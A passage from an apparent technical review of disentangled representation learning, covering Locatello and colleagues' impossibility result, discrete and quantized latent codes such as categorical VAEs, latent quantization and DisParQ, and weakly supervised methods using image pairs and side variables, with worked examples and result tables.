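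The general theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors that have a probability density. The proof converts each factor to its percentile and then to the matching value of a standard normal variable. It multiplies the list of these values by a matrix that preserves distances and has no zero entries, then reverses the two conversions. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but a change in any old factor changes all the new ones.

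Locatello and colleagues build such matrices with the formula I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1. With six factors and every entry of v equal to 1/√6, multiplying the factor values by the matrix subtracts a third of their sum from each value. This rule produced the entangled code for 3D Shapes in the first table.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to discrete factors, because they have no density, but making a code discrete doesn't remove the ambiguity. Let a and b be the floor and wall colours in 3D Shapes, each numbered from 0 to 9. Suppose a code replaces them with the last digits of a + b and a + 2b. Each of the 100 pairs of colours gets its own new pair, so the new numbers are also independent and equally common. But changing the floor colour always changes both numbers, and so does changing the wall colour by any amount other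 than 5.

### What the theorem leaves open

A method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others, suits the data. The β-VAE, for example, adds separate noise to each dimension. If size needs more precision than brightness, it can therefore encode z₁ and z₂ in fewer bits than u₁ and u₂, so it favours them. But it would favour z₁ and z₂ just as strongly if the data came from the second renderer, where they are the wrong answer. This is why Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled codes requires suitable assumptions about both the model and the data.

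Other assumptions could also help. The second renderer in the example has to undo a rotation before it draws anything, so a network that learns simple functions more easily might learn the first instead. Assuming a linear mixture helps too. Locatello and colleagues note that independent component analysis, an older branch of statistics, can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if they aren't normally distributed, but generally not from a nonlinear one. A 1999 result had already established this kind of ambiguity for nonlinear mixtures. The 2019 theorem adds an explicit way to build codes in which every factor affects every dimension.

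The theorem also assumes that the learner sees separate images with no further information. Given pairs of images known to share a factor, or a few labels, the learner could distinguish the two renderers.

### The 2019 study

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough in practice. They compared six methods, each at six penalty strengths: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. For every method and strength, they trained models with 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights) on each of seven datasets. All 12,600 models had the same network design and ten latent dimensions. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*, 3D Shapes, and two collections of pictures, one of cars and one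 of toys.

The penalties mostly worked as intended on the noisy codes z, whose total correlation was generally low and, for several methods, fell as the penalty grew. But researchers usually take the means μ as the representation, and the total correlation of the means often rose. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly, was the exception. Noise can hide dependence between the means. For example, if the means of two nearly unused dimensions each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.99, their total correlation is 1.96 nats. After the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1, it is less than 0.0001.

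Locatello and colleagues scored every model on six measures of disentanglement to find out what determined the quality of a code. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average, and method and setting together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, and a run with a good seed often beat one with a better setting but a bad seed.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. Averaged over the six measures, the choice of method alone explained about 65% of the variance on the toy pictures but only 20% on 3D Shapes. Even so, no method was consistently best.

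This wouldn't matter much if a builder could train many models and recognise the disentangled ones without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried to do so using the reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the VAE's overall objective and the total correlation, but none of these worked reliably. The scores that do work need many labels or access to the process that made the images.

They also tried choosing settings on labelled data and reusing them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting that scored highest for one seed, then compared a model trained with that setting but a different seed against a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

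| How the two models were scored | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| With the score used to choose the setting | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| With a different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 59.3% figure is the relevant one for someone who has labels for one dataset and wants to learn the factors of another. Chance alone would give about 50%, so transferring the setting gives only a small advantage. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version, which are nearly the same dataset.

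Finally, the study tested whether disentangled codes help predictors learn from few examples, the benefit that motivates much of this work. Predictors had to recover the true factor values from each code, and Locatello and colleagues divided their accuracy after 100 training examples by their accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled codes didn't reliably have a higher ratio. Boosted decision trees, which split the data on one dimension at a time, showed some improvement on 3D Shapes. That fits the earlier argument that disentanglement helps a learner biased towards rules with few entries, but many other results showed no clear gain.

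Locatello and colleagues list several limits of their study. Most of the images were synthetic, and the factors were few, independent, discrete and evenly distributed. All the models used the same convolutional design, and they didn't vary the number of latent dimensions, the optimiser or the batch size. A method might have done better with settings other than the six tested for it. They also wrote their own versions of the methods, using batches of 64 images where the original work used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. They urge particular caution about the result on learning from few examples, because the models didn't reliably produce disentangled codes. They didn't test other possible benefits, such as interpretability and fairness.

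The result about seeds is more worrying because the data are simple, with the independent and evenly distributed factors that these methods assume. The result is weaker evidence about methods with different assumptions.

### Unlabelled methods since 2019

Many newer methods replace the VAE's decoder with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The pictures are much sharper, but nothing makes an ordinary diffusion model separate the factors, so researchers still have to add a bias. DisDiff, from 2023, penalises an estimate of the information that different parts of the code share. *DiffSDA* (2025) applies diffusion to sequences and assumes that each one has a static part and a part that changes over time. In a video of a person talking, for example, these could be the face and its movements. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow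 Matching* uses a related kind of generator, which carries noise smoothly towards an image, and trains it to follow a separate flow for each factor. It criticises earlier diffusion methods for encouraging independent factors but often failing to match them to meaningful ones.

In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) state their assumption as a rule for mixing codes. An encoder turns each image into a code made of several short vectors. Training combines some vectors from one image with some from another and decodes the result into a new image. If each vector holds one factor, the new image should look like a real one.

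The mixing rule depends on the kind of factor. For attributes like floor colour and wall colour, an image has exactly one of each, so each position in the new code comes from either the first image or the second. Objects are interchangeable, so a new scene can combine any objects from both images. For scenes with a global style and several objects, the user reserves some positions for style and applies the object rule to the rest.

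The method then applies two losses to the mixed picture. The first uses a diffusion model trained on the same dataset to push the picture towards realism. On its own, this loss could lead to realistic pictures unrelated to the mixed code. To prevent this, the picture goes through the encoder again, and the second loss pushes the resulting code to be closer to the mixed code than to the codes of other images. Both losses adjust only the encoder, so the decoder can't learn to make realistic pictures from a badly organised code.

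Jung and colleagues compared the method with older ones on 3D Shapes. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the code separates the factors better.

| Method | FactorVAE score | DCI score |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.840 | 0.611 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.873 | 0.613 |
| DisDiff | 0.902 | 0.723 |
| Compositional mixing | 0.975 | 0.837 |

These are averages over ten runs, which makes them more informative than the best run of each method. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm, mixing scored 0.708 and 0.458, while FactorVAE scored 0.152 and 0.240. On pictures of cars, however, DisDiff had a higher FactorVAE score than mixing (0.976 against 0.877).

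Whether mixing can rule out the theorem's rotated factors depends on how the true factors are distributed. Suppose size and brightness are uniform between −1 and 1 instead of normal. The images with z = (1, 1) and z = (1, −1) have rotated codes (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0). Combining the second image's first number with the first image's second number gives (1.41, 1.41), which decodes to a size of 2 and a brightness of 0. No real image has a size of 2, so the realism loss can penalise this code. With normal factors, however, every mixture of rotated codes is as plausible as the original images. Even when the factors are uniform, the theorem's general construction passes the test, because its new factors are independent and fill the same range as the old ones. The losses alone therefore can't exclude every entangled code, and the good scores must also depend on which solutions the networks tend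 to learn. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee.

The mixing rule also has to match the kind of factor in the images. In a separate test on 3D Shapes, replacing the attribute rule with the object rule reduced the FactorVAE score from 1.000 to 0.634 and the DCI score from 0.887 to 0.127. On scenes with several objects, replacing the object rule with the attribute rule reduced accuracy at predicting an object's shape from its code from 87% to 65%. The images need no labels, but the user must already know whether they vary in attributes, objects or both, which Jung and colleagues list as a limitation.

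## Making the code discrete

Restricting a code to a grid of separate values rules out most of the rotations that leave a normally distributed code unchanged, because those rotations would move points off the grid. Several methods since 2023 rely on this property, and one from October 2026 uses discrete codes to describe the parts of objects in ordinary photographs. Training such a code is difficult because a choice among separate values has no useful gradient.

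### Training a network to choose

Training a network relies on gradients, which estimate how the error would change if each of the network's values changed slightly. Suppose one position in a code is set to the highest-scoring of three categories, whose scores are 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3. Raising the second score to 1.2 doesn't change the choice, so it doesn't change the error. The gradient for that score is therefore zero, and it can't guide training toward the second category even if that choice would reduce the error.

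One solution, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the hard choice with a soft one that sharpens during training. The encoder gives each category j a positive weight αⱼ. Training adds random noise gⱼ = −ln(−ln U) to ln αⱼ, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and computes

yⱼ = exp((ln αⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((ln αₖ + gₖ)/τ).

Because of the noise, category j has the largest y with probability proportional to αⱼ. Lowering the temperature τ brings the result closer to 1 for one category and 0 for the others. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and noise of 0.2, 2.0 and −0.4, the result is (0.356, 0.616, 0.028) at τ = 1 and (0.004, 0.996, 0.000) at τ = 0.1. Both results vary smoothly with the weights, so gradients can reach the encoder.

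The other solution is to round and then ignore the rounding when computing gradients. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets out the equations for the VQ-VAE, a 2017 model that does this. The encoder outputs a vector, and the model replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook. Training then copies the gradient at the rounded value back to the unrounded one, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.62 and the nearest entry is 0.8. If a value lower than 0.8 would reduce the error, training lowers the 0.62. The copied gradient doesn't reach the codebook, so the VQ-VAE adds a loss that pulls the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. A second loss pulls the output towards the entry.

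### A categorical VAE

*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) replaces the normal distributions in a VAE with categorical ones. The encoder outputs weights for 64 categories in each of ten latent dimensions, and the model draws a Gumbel-softmax sample for each dimension. The temperature τ stays at 1 while the scale of the noise gradually rises from 0.5 to 2. Stronger noise easily overturns a slight preference for one category, which presumably pushes the encoder to favour one heavily.

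Ordinary categories have no order, so every pair is equally far apart. Friede and colleagues place the categories at equal steps along a line and give the decoder the average position, weighted by y. With three categories at 0, 0.5 and 1, the soft sample above becomes 0.336 and the sharp one 0.498. Uncertainty between neighbouring categories causes smaller errors than uncertainty between distant ones, so similar images tend to end up in neighbouring categories.

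Friede and colleagues prove that two dimensions of a Gaussian code can rotate freely if they have the same variance, as the dimensions for horizontal and vertical position might. On a square grid with spacing 1, however, a 45-degree turn takes the point (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which is not on the grid. Only quarter turns map the grid onto itself, and they merely swap or reverse the axes.

A point's nearest neighbours on the grid lie along the axes, while its diagonal neighbours are 1.41 times as far away. If the most similar images usually differ in one factor, keeping them close together on the grid aligns that factor with an axis. Friede and colleagues suspect that the most similar images do usually differ in one factor in many datasets, because pixels turn smooth changes into steps.

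The grid allows some entangled codes, such as one that replaces floor colour a and wall colour b with the last digits of a + b and a + 2b. But in that code, one step in floor colour moves an image at least 1.41 grid steps, and one step in wall colour moves it at least 2.24. This places similar images further apart, so the model's bias towards keeping them close works against the code. The benefit therefore depends on the categories being ordered as well as discrete.

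Friede and colleagues trained 50 copies of each model on images of a circle that varied only in position. More than a quarter of the categorical codes were aligned with the axes, while even the best Gaussian codes were rotated. So the grid makes aligned codes more likely but does not guarantee them.

They then compared the models on six standard datasets, mainly with the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, this score is the difference in information about the factor between the two most informative latent dimensions, divided by the factor's total uncertainty. The table gives median scores in percent. The last column shows the categorical VAE with FactorVAE's penalty added.

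| Dataset | FactorVAE | Categorical VAE | Categorical VAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 17.4 | 17.4 | 21.7 |
| Coloured dSprites | 14.3 | 9.4 | 15.5 |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 25.3 | 19.0 | 23.2 |
| Cars3D | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.9 |
| 3D Shapes | 34.7 | 28.8 | 42.4 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 11.1 | 12.8 | 30.5 |

Without the penalty, the categorical VAE's median MIG was 50% to 336% higher than an ordinary VAE's on every dataset except SmallNORB. With the penalty, the 75th-percentile scores on MPI3D were about the same for Gaussian and categorical codes (31.3 and 32.1), but the 25th-percentile scores were 6.9 for Gaussian and 26.0 for categorical. Discreteness mostly made good runs more common on that dataset. The scores are still far from 100, even on 3D Shapes.

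Categorical VAEs also make it possible to choose among trained models without labels, which Locatello and colleagues couldn't do reliably for Gaussian ones. Friede and colleagues round the code to whole categories and measure how much the VAE's objective changes. The change is zero if the code is fully discrete. Picking the models with the smallest change gave a MIG of 39.5 on dSprites, compared with a median of 21.7, and an average gain of 22% across the six datasets. But on 3D Shapes the chosen models scored slightly below the median, and Friede and colleagues caution that the measure doesn't correlate strongly with disentanglement.

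### Latent quantization

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) uses rounding instead of a soft choice and gives each latent dimension its own small codebook of single numbers. Suppose a code has three dimensions with three allowed values each, and the encoder outputs (0.35, 0.62, −0.48).

| Dimension | Allowed values | Encoder output | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
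| 1 | −1.0, 0.0, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −0.6, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.9, −0.2, 0.7 | −0.48 | −0.2 |

The decoder receives (0.0, 0.8, −0.2). Nine stored numbers, three per dimension, produce 27 possible codes, and if training changes the 0.8 to 0.7, the nine codes that use it all change. A VQ-VAE that stored the same 27 codes as separate vectors could change each one independently, so training would not favor a consistent meaning for the second number. With shared values, decoding is easier if 0.8 in the second dimension always means the same thing, such as a red floor.

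Hsu and colleagues add strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images will be close to the true one. On four datasets, they measure modularity, which is 1 if each latent dimension carries information about only one factor.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | β-TCVAE | VQ-VAE | Latent quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
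| 3D Shapes | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

These scores depend on the weight decay and the separate codebooks as well as on rounding. Without the weight decay, modularity on 3D Shapes fell from 0.95 to 0.69. Sharing one codebook among all the dimensions made no difference on 3D Shapes but reduced the average over the four datasets from 0.76 to 0.68. Hsu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does. They also worry that it may suit these benchmarks too well, because the benchmarks' true factors are discrete, like the code.

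*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, combines the quantized grid with preferences for independent latent dimensions and for a decoder in which each dimension has little influence on how the others affect the output. Using existing versions of all three together brought little benefit, but adapted versions gave the best results at the time on four image benchmarks.

There is also a theoretical case for recovering factors in discrete form. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) assumes that the density of the true factors has sharp jumps that form a grid. For example, objects might become abruptly rarer above a certain size, whatever their brightness, and above a certain brightness, whatever their size. A smooth, reversible mapping can bend these jumps but not remove them. As *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) states the theorem, a learner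 that realigns the jumps with the axes of its representation recovers which grid cell each image belongs to, up to the order and direction of the dimensions.

The theorem doesn't require size and brightness to be independent, but it doesn't cover an image's position within its cell. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because a normal distribution has no jumps. It is not yet known how often image factors have such jumps. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* shows some in recordings of human movement.

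### A code for each object

The methods above produce one code for a whole image, which doesn't suit a scene with several objects. A code with one position for colour can't record that the cube is red and the sphere is blue. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a method that gives each object its own discrete code.

An encoder divides the image into slots, one per object, and each slot into blocks, which should each hold one factor such as colour or shape. The blocks are continuous vectors that the encoder learns by reconstructing unlabelled images. A clustering algorithm then groups the vectors for each block separately, and the method stores one or more representative vectors from each cluster, along with the cluster's number. For a new image, the method compares each block with that block's stored vectors and assigns it the cluster number of the closest one. An object's code might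 be A3, B1, C7, where the letter is the block and the number is the cluster. Because the clustering happens after the encoder is trained, no gradient has to pass through the discrete choice of cluster.

The stored vectors make the code easy to inspect. A person can compare examples of A3 with examples of A5, check which clusters are most similar, or replace an object's A3 vector with an A5 vector and have the decoder draw the result.

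The stored examples also make the code easy to revise. If clusters A3 and A5 both contain purple objects, a person can merge them by changing every stored 5 in block A to a 3. They can also delete a misplaced example or a whole cluster, or add an example to a concept that the stored ones cover badly. None of this requires retraining. But if a block mixes colour with material, relabelling clusters won't separate the two, so the encoder needs more training.

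*Neural Concept Binder* reports that the discrete step preserves performance on later tasks, including Sudoku puzzles with pictures of simple rendered objects instead of digits.

### Parts and attributes in photographs

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, start from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images without labels or text. They leave DINOv2 unchanged and learn a discrete description of its output, again without class labels, part labels or language. The finished model describes an image in five steps:

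1. DINOv2 turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a second pretrained network refines it to 32 by 32 locations.
2. The method compares these vectors with a bank of 1,024 learned prototypes and keeps the 16 that match best across the image. These are the image's concepts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose.
3. Each location goes to the closest of the 16 concepts, so their regions never overlap.
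4. For each concept, the method takes the average feature vector of its region and subtracts the prototype, after scaling both to the same length. The difference describes how this wheel departs from the typical wheel. The method converts it to 768 numbers, splits them into 16 groups, and rounds each group to one of 64 codebook entries. The 16 resulting choices are the concept's attribute.
5. A small transformer receives only the concepts, their locations and their attributes, and predicts the single vector with which DINOv2 summarises the whole image.

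The description takes 5,792 bits: 160 for which concepts occur, 4,096 for where they are and 1,536 for their attributes. The codebooks it uses are large, though, containing about 50 million numbers in total.

Training combines both ways around the gradient problem. The model makes hard choices when it computes its output, but training computes gradients as if it had used a soft mixture. Training also has two stages. The model first learns the concepts using continuous attributes, then learns to round the attributes while the concepts stay fixed.

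To measure how much information survives, Pardyl and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the predicted summary vector and on DINOv2's own summary vector. This test, called a linear probe, uses class labels only to train the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | DINOv2 | DisParQ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 55.4 | 55.3 |
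| CUB (birds) | 90.4 | 89.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.2 | 91.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The discrete description therefore keeps nearly all the information needed for these classifications. But the classifiers use the transformer's continuous output, so their scores don't show that a person or a short rule could determine the class from the list of parts. To link predictions to parts, Pardyl and colleagues removed one concept at a time and measured how much the predicted class's score fell. In 25 examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall.

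A study tested whether 120 participants could recognise the concepts. Each question showed examples of a concept and asked which of four marked regions in a new image matched it. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 52% for two earlier methods and 25% for guessing.

DisParQ separates which part is present from how it looks, but it doesn't separate the factors of that part's appearance. Nothing in the training makes one group of an attribute encode colour and another encode texture. The attributes of animal heads, for instance, cluster by species, with leopards near other leopards. A person therefore can't change only the colour of a wheel by editing a single entry.

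### What a discrete code loses

The most obvious loss from making the code discrete is fine detail. In a model that reconstructs its input, this loss appears as blur. Friede and colleagues report that their reconstructions are recognisable but can be blurry, particularly in the shape of the object. DisParQ does not reconstruct images, but the loss shows up in its accuracy when the attributes are changed. On a dataset of animals and vehicles, removing the attributes reduced linear-probe accuracy by 12.2 points. With 6 bits of attributes per concept, accuracy was about 2 points lower than with the standard 96 bits. Continuous attributes scored only 0.5 points higher than the standard.

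Accuracy may not reflect this kind of loss. For each occurrence of a concept, Pardyl and colleagues also compared the five occurrences with the most similar attributes before and after rounding. Only 55% to 78% of them stayed the same, depending on the dataset and concept. The lost detail may not matter for classification, but it might matter to someone searching for a particular shade or texture.

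A continuous factor, or one with many values, may spread over several dimensions. Hsu and colleagues gave each dimension ten values, but some factors in their datasets have up to 40, so the model used several dimensions for those factors. If two dimensions work like the tens and units digits of a number, a small rotation from position 19 to position 20 changes both, and neither can be interpreted alone. Spreading a factor this way lowers compactness, which measures whether each factor stays in one dimension, but not modularity, because each dimension still follows only one factor. On 3D Shapes, latent quantization scored 0.95 for modularity but only 0.55 for compactness, partly because the model had twice as many dimensions as factors.

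Codebook entries can also go unused. If the first codebook in the worked example contained the value 5.0, an encoder with outputs between −1 and 1 would never select it. Training adjusts only the selected entries, so the value would stay at 5.0. Counting how often each entry is selected reveals the problem. Pardyl and colleagues replace any prototype that makes up less than one in 10,000 selections with features from a current image. Without this step, linear-probe accuracy fell by 2.3 points, but purity, which measures how consistently each concept matches one kind of part, fell by 13.4.

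Finite scalar quantization squeezes each dimension into a fixed range and rounds it to a whole number, so it needs no learned codebook. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to avoid unused codebook entries and unstable training. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) lists it among the methods current image models use to turn pictures into discrete symbols, along with variants that allow only two values per dimension.

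Adding more entries can cause the opposite problem, splitting one concept into many. When Pardyl and colleagues enlarged the bank from 1,024 to 8,192 prototypes, purity rose by 4 points, but consistency, which measures whether a single concept marks the same part in every image, fell from 16.3 to 5.8. Linear-probe accuracy changed by only 0.4 points, so it did not reflect the drop in consistency.

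### Why the values still have no names

The number of a codebook entry is arbitrary. Swapping entries 2 and 3 and updating everything that refers to them doesn't change the model's predictions. Training on images alone therefore can't determine that entry 2 should be "red", or even that the dimension should be "colour". People have to add the names afterwards by looking at examples or by using a model that relates images to text.

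Pardyl and colleagues tried the second approach. They trained small networks to map DisParQ's concepts into the representation space of a vision-language model, then chose the closest of 102,171 words and phrases as each concept's name. A name counted as correct if it was closer to the region's correct label than to any other label in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct names for the version trained on ImageNet, averaged over concepts.

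| Source of the name | Objects | Parts of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Average appearance of the concept | 30.1 | 15.3 |
| Concept and its attribute in the image | 53.1 | 23.7 |
| Vision-language model looking at the region | 73.8 | 29.8 |

Names improve when they depend on the attribute, which suggests that one concept often covers things people would name differently. Part names are poor even when the vision-language model is given the region itself, so that model causes much of the difficulty. The same text encoder chose and scored the names, so the percentages aren't an independent check of what the concepts mean.

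## Adding weak supervision: image pairs, groups and a few labels

Single unlabelled images don't determine which code is disentangled, but weak supervision can. It provides partial hints about the factors instead of full labels. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

| Hint | What someone has to supply | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Video frames, or other pairs that differ in a few unknown factors | Only the pairing | Which factors are separate, but not their names |
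| A side variable, such as the time of each photograph | A record that often exists already | The same, if the factors vary differently at different times |
| Pairs that share a known factor | Which factor they share | Which part of the code determines that factor |
| Labels for a few images | The value of each factor | Which dimension holds which factor, and its name |
| Corrections to a trained model | A person who inspects its concepts | Whether it has merged or split concepts |

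Pairs can be easier to collect than labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is easier to find pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. People can also often tell which of two objects is larger without measuring either.

### The pair method

In two neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm, some joints have usually moved and others haven't. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turn this into a training method that doesn't need to know which factors changed, or how many. It assumes only that something changed and something else stayed the same. Each training step works as follows:

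1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in every latent dimension for each of the two images.
2. For each dimension, the method computes the KL divergence δ between the two images' distributions. A small δ means that the encoder gives both images nearly the same value.
3. The method sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δ, and treats every dimension below it as shared.
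4. In each shared dimension, it gives both images the same distribution, using the average of their means and the average of their variances.
5. The decoder rebuilds both images from the adjusted codes, and training uses the β-VAE objective for the two images together.

Suppose two pictures from 3D Shapes differ only in the object's colour, which is 5 in one and 8 in the other, and a half-trained encoder has six latent dimensions, each with σ = 0.2. When the standard deviations are equal, δ is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²).

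| Dimension | Mean, first picture | Mean, second picture | δ | Means after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.125 | −0.35 and −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 18 | 0.50 and 1.70 |
| 4 | −1.10 | −0.70 | 2 | −0.90 and −0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.125 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

The threshold is 9, so only dimension 3 keeps its two values, and the decoder has to reproduce both colours from codes that differ only in that dimension. Dimension 4 held some of the colour information, which averaging erased. The reconstructions therefore improve if the encoder moves all the colour information into dimension 3.

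A δ of 2 could also come from a small but real change, such as a slight turn of the camera, and the method would erase that too. The threshold can therefore miscount the changed factors even when the encoder is disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues remark that it is always right in that case. If colour has a δ of 18, viewing angle has a δ of 2 and the rest have 0, the threshold is still 9 and the method counts one change instead of two. They offer no formal guarantee for the threshold on arbitrary data, but found that it worked surprisingly well.

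### Results with pairs

Their study compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets: dSprites, 3D Shapes, the robot-arm pictures in MPI3D, and the collections of cars and toys. The pair method separated the factors better than the unsupervised methods, and was competitive even when the researchers used full labels to pick the best unsupervised models. In most cases β = 1 worked best, so a heavy penalty was no longer necessary.

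Pairs also let researchers recognise a good model without labels, which wasn't reliably possible in the 2019 study of unsupervised methods. The researchers using pairs chose the models that best rebuilt the images after averaging.

However, the image pairs were made by changing known factors in existing datasets, not taken from ordinary video. In a real video, an approaching car's apparent size and position change together, and many other things may change slightly.

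The method's results also vary between datasets. Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, tested a version that is given the number of factors that changed in each pair. They compared it with their own method, Soft TPR, which is given the identity of the changed factor. The table gives average DCI scores over five runs, where 1 is best.

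| Dataset | Pair method | Soft TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| Cars3D | 0.664 | 0.863 |
| MPI3D | 0.343 | 0.828 |

Soft TPR spreads every factor over the whole code in a way that it can reverse. It gives each factor a fixed vector and each value a learned one. Suppose the factor vectors are (1, 1) for colour and (1, −1) for shape, and the value vectors are (2, 1) for red and (1, 3) for cube. Multiplying each entry of a value vector by each entry of its factor vector gives a grid of four numbers. Adding the grids for a red cube gives

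| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 |

Colour and shape can both be recovered from the code, although it looks entangled because a change of colour can alter all four numbers. Averaging the two numbers in each row gives (2, 1), which represents red, and halving their difference gives (1, 3), which represents cube.

The representation is "soft" because the encoder's output only has to be close to such a sum. The method recovers the value vectors, rounds each one to the nearest entry in a codebook and draws the image from the result. For each training pair, it pushes the two rounded vectors for the changed factor further apart than those for the other factors. Swapping the changed factor's two vectors should also turn one image into the other.

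Being told which factor changed doesn't fully explain Soft TPR's result on MPI3D, because the other weakly supervised methods given this information scored at most 0.355. When Sun and colleagues forced the encoder to match the sum exactly and made the code less spread out, Soft TPR's score fell from 0.828 to 0.225.

### When hints identify the factors

Factors are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions are enough to recover them, up to harmless changes such as their order. In the earlier example of size and brightness, image pairs can make the factors identifiable. If only brightness differs between the two images, one number changes in the correct code, while both change in the code rotated by 45 degrees. The information that one factor stayed the same therefore rules out the rotated code.

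Locatello and colleagues prove a general version of this result for independent, continuous factors and a smooth, reversible mapping from factors to images. With unlimited image pairs and a known number of changed factors, a learner can recover the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that the number of changed factors can differ between pairs as long as it is known for each one.

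The pairs must also single out each factor. If some pairs share floor colour, wall colour and size, and others share size, shape and viewing angle, size is the only factor that both groups share. The theorem requires such an overlap for every factor. This is stricter than necessary because it excludes the easiest case, where six factors change one at a time. Any two groups then have at least four shared factors in common, so their overlap never isolates a single factor, but each group already isolates the factor that changes.

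Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties to analyse weak supervision about known factors. A latent dimension is consistent with size if the object's size never changes while that dimension stays fixed. It is restricted to size if changing only that dimension affects nothing but size. A disentangled dimension has both properties.

Labelling one factor, or collecting pairs that share it, guarantees only consistency. Suppose the floor and wall colours in 3D Shapes are numbered from 0 to 9, and a code stores the floor colour a and the last digit of a + b, where b is the wall colour. The first number is consistent with floor colour because fixing it fixes the floor. But if the second number is 7, changing the first from 2 to 3 also changes the wall from 5 to 4. Floor labels can't be used to detect this problem, because the first number is always correct.

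Pairs in which only one known factor changes guarantee restriction instead. If either property holds for every factor, the representation is fully disentangled. Hints about groups of factors can also be combined. For example, a learner can restrict a dimension to shape if it has some pairs in which only size and shape change, and others in which only shape and colour change. These rules work even if the factors aren't independent.

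Across 864 models trained on 3D Shapes, the two properties were strongly correlated even though each model received hints that guaranteed at most one of them for a single factor. Labelling one factor can therefore seem to separate it fully, when the separation depends on the model's inductive bias.

These guarantees assume that the trained generator reproduces the distribution of the real pairs, which is not easy. Shu and colleagues reported consistently high scores with GANs when they had hints for every factor, but Sun and colleagues' version of Shu's method scored only 0.017 on DCI for 3D Shapes.

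A side variable recorded with each image, such as a time or a class label, can replace the pairs. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the factors are independent for any given value of this variable, but that their distributions can change with its value.

Suppose size and brightness both have a variance of 1 in daytime photographs, but the variance of brightness rises to 4 at night. By day, the two numbers in the rotated code are uncorrelated. At night, each has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A learner that requires independence at both times can reject this code. If night changed only the average brightness, the rotated numbers would stay independent and this requirement would not rule out the code.

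The general theorem requires at least nk + 1 values of the side variable, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of parameters that describe each factor's distribution. Six normally distributed factors whose means and variances both change would need 13 values. The values must also affect the factors in sufficiently different ways. In simulated signals with five sources and 40 time segments, the average correlation between true and recovered sources was above 0.95, while three ordinary VAE methods failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended the theorem to discrete observations but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

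### Training with a few labels

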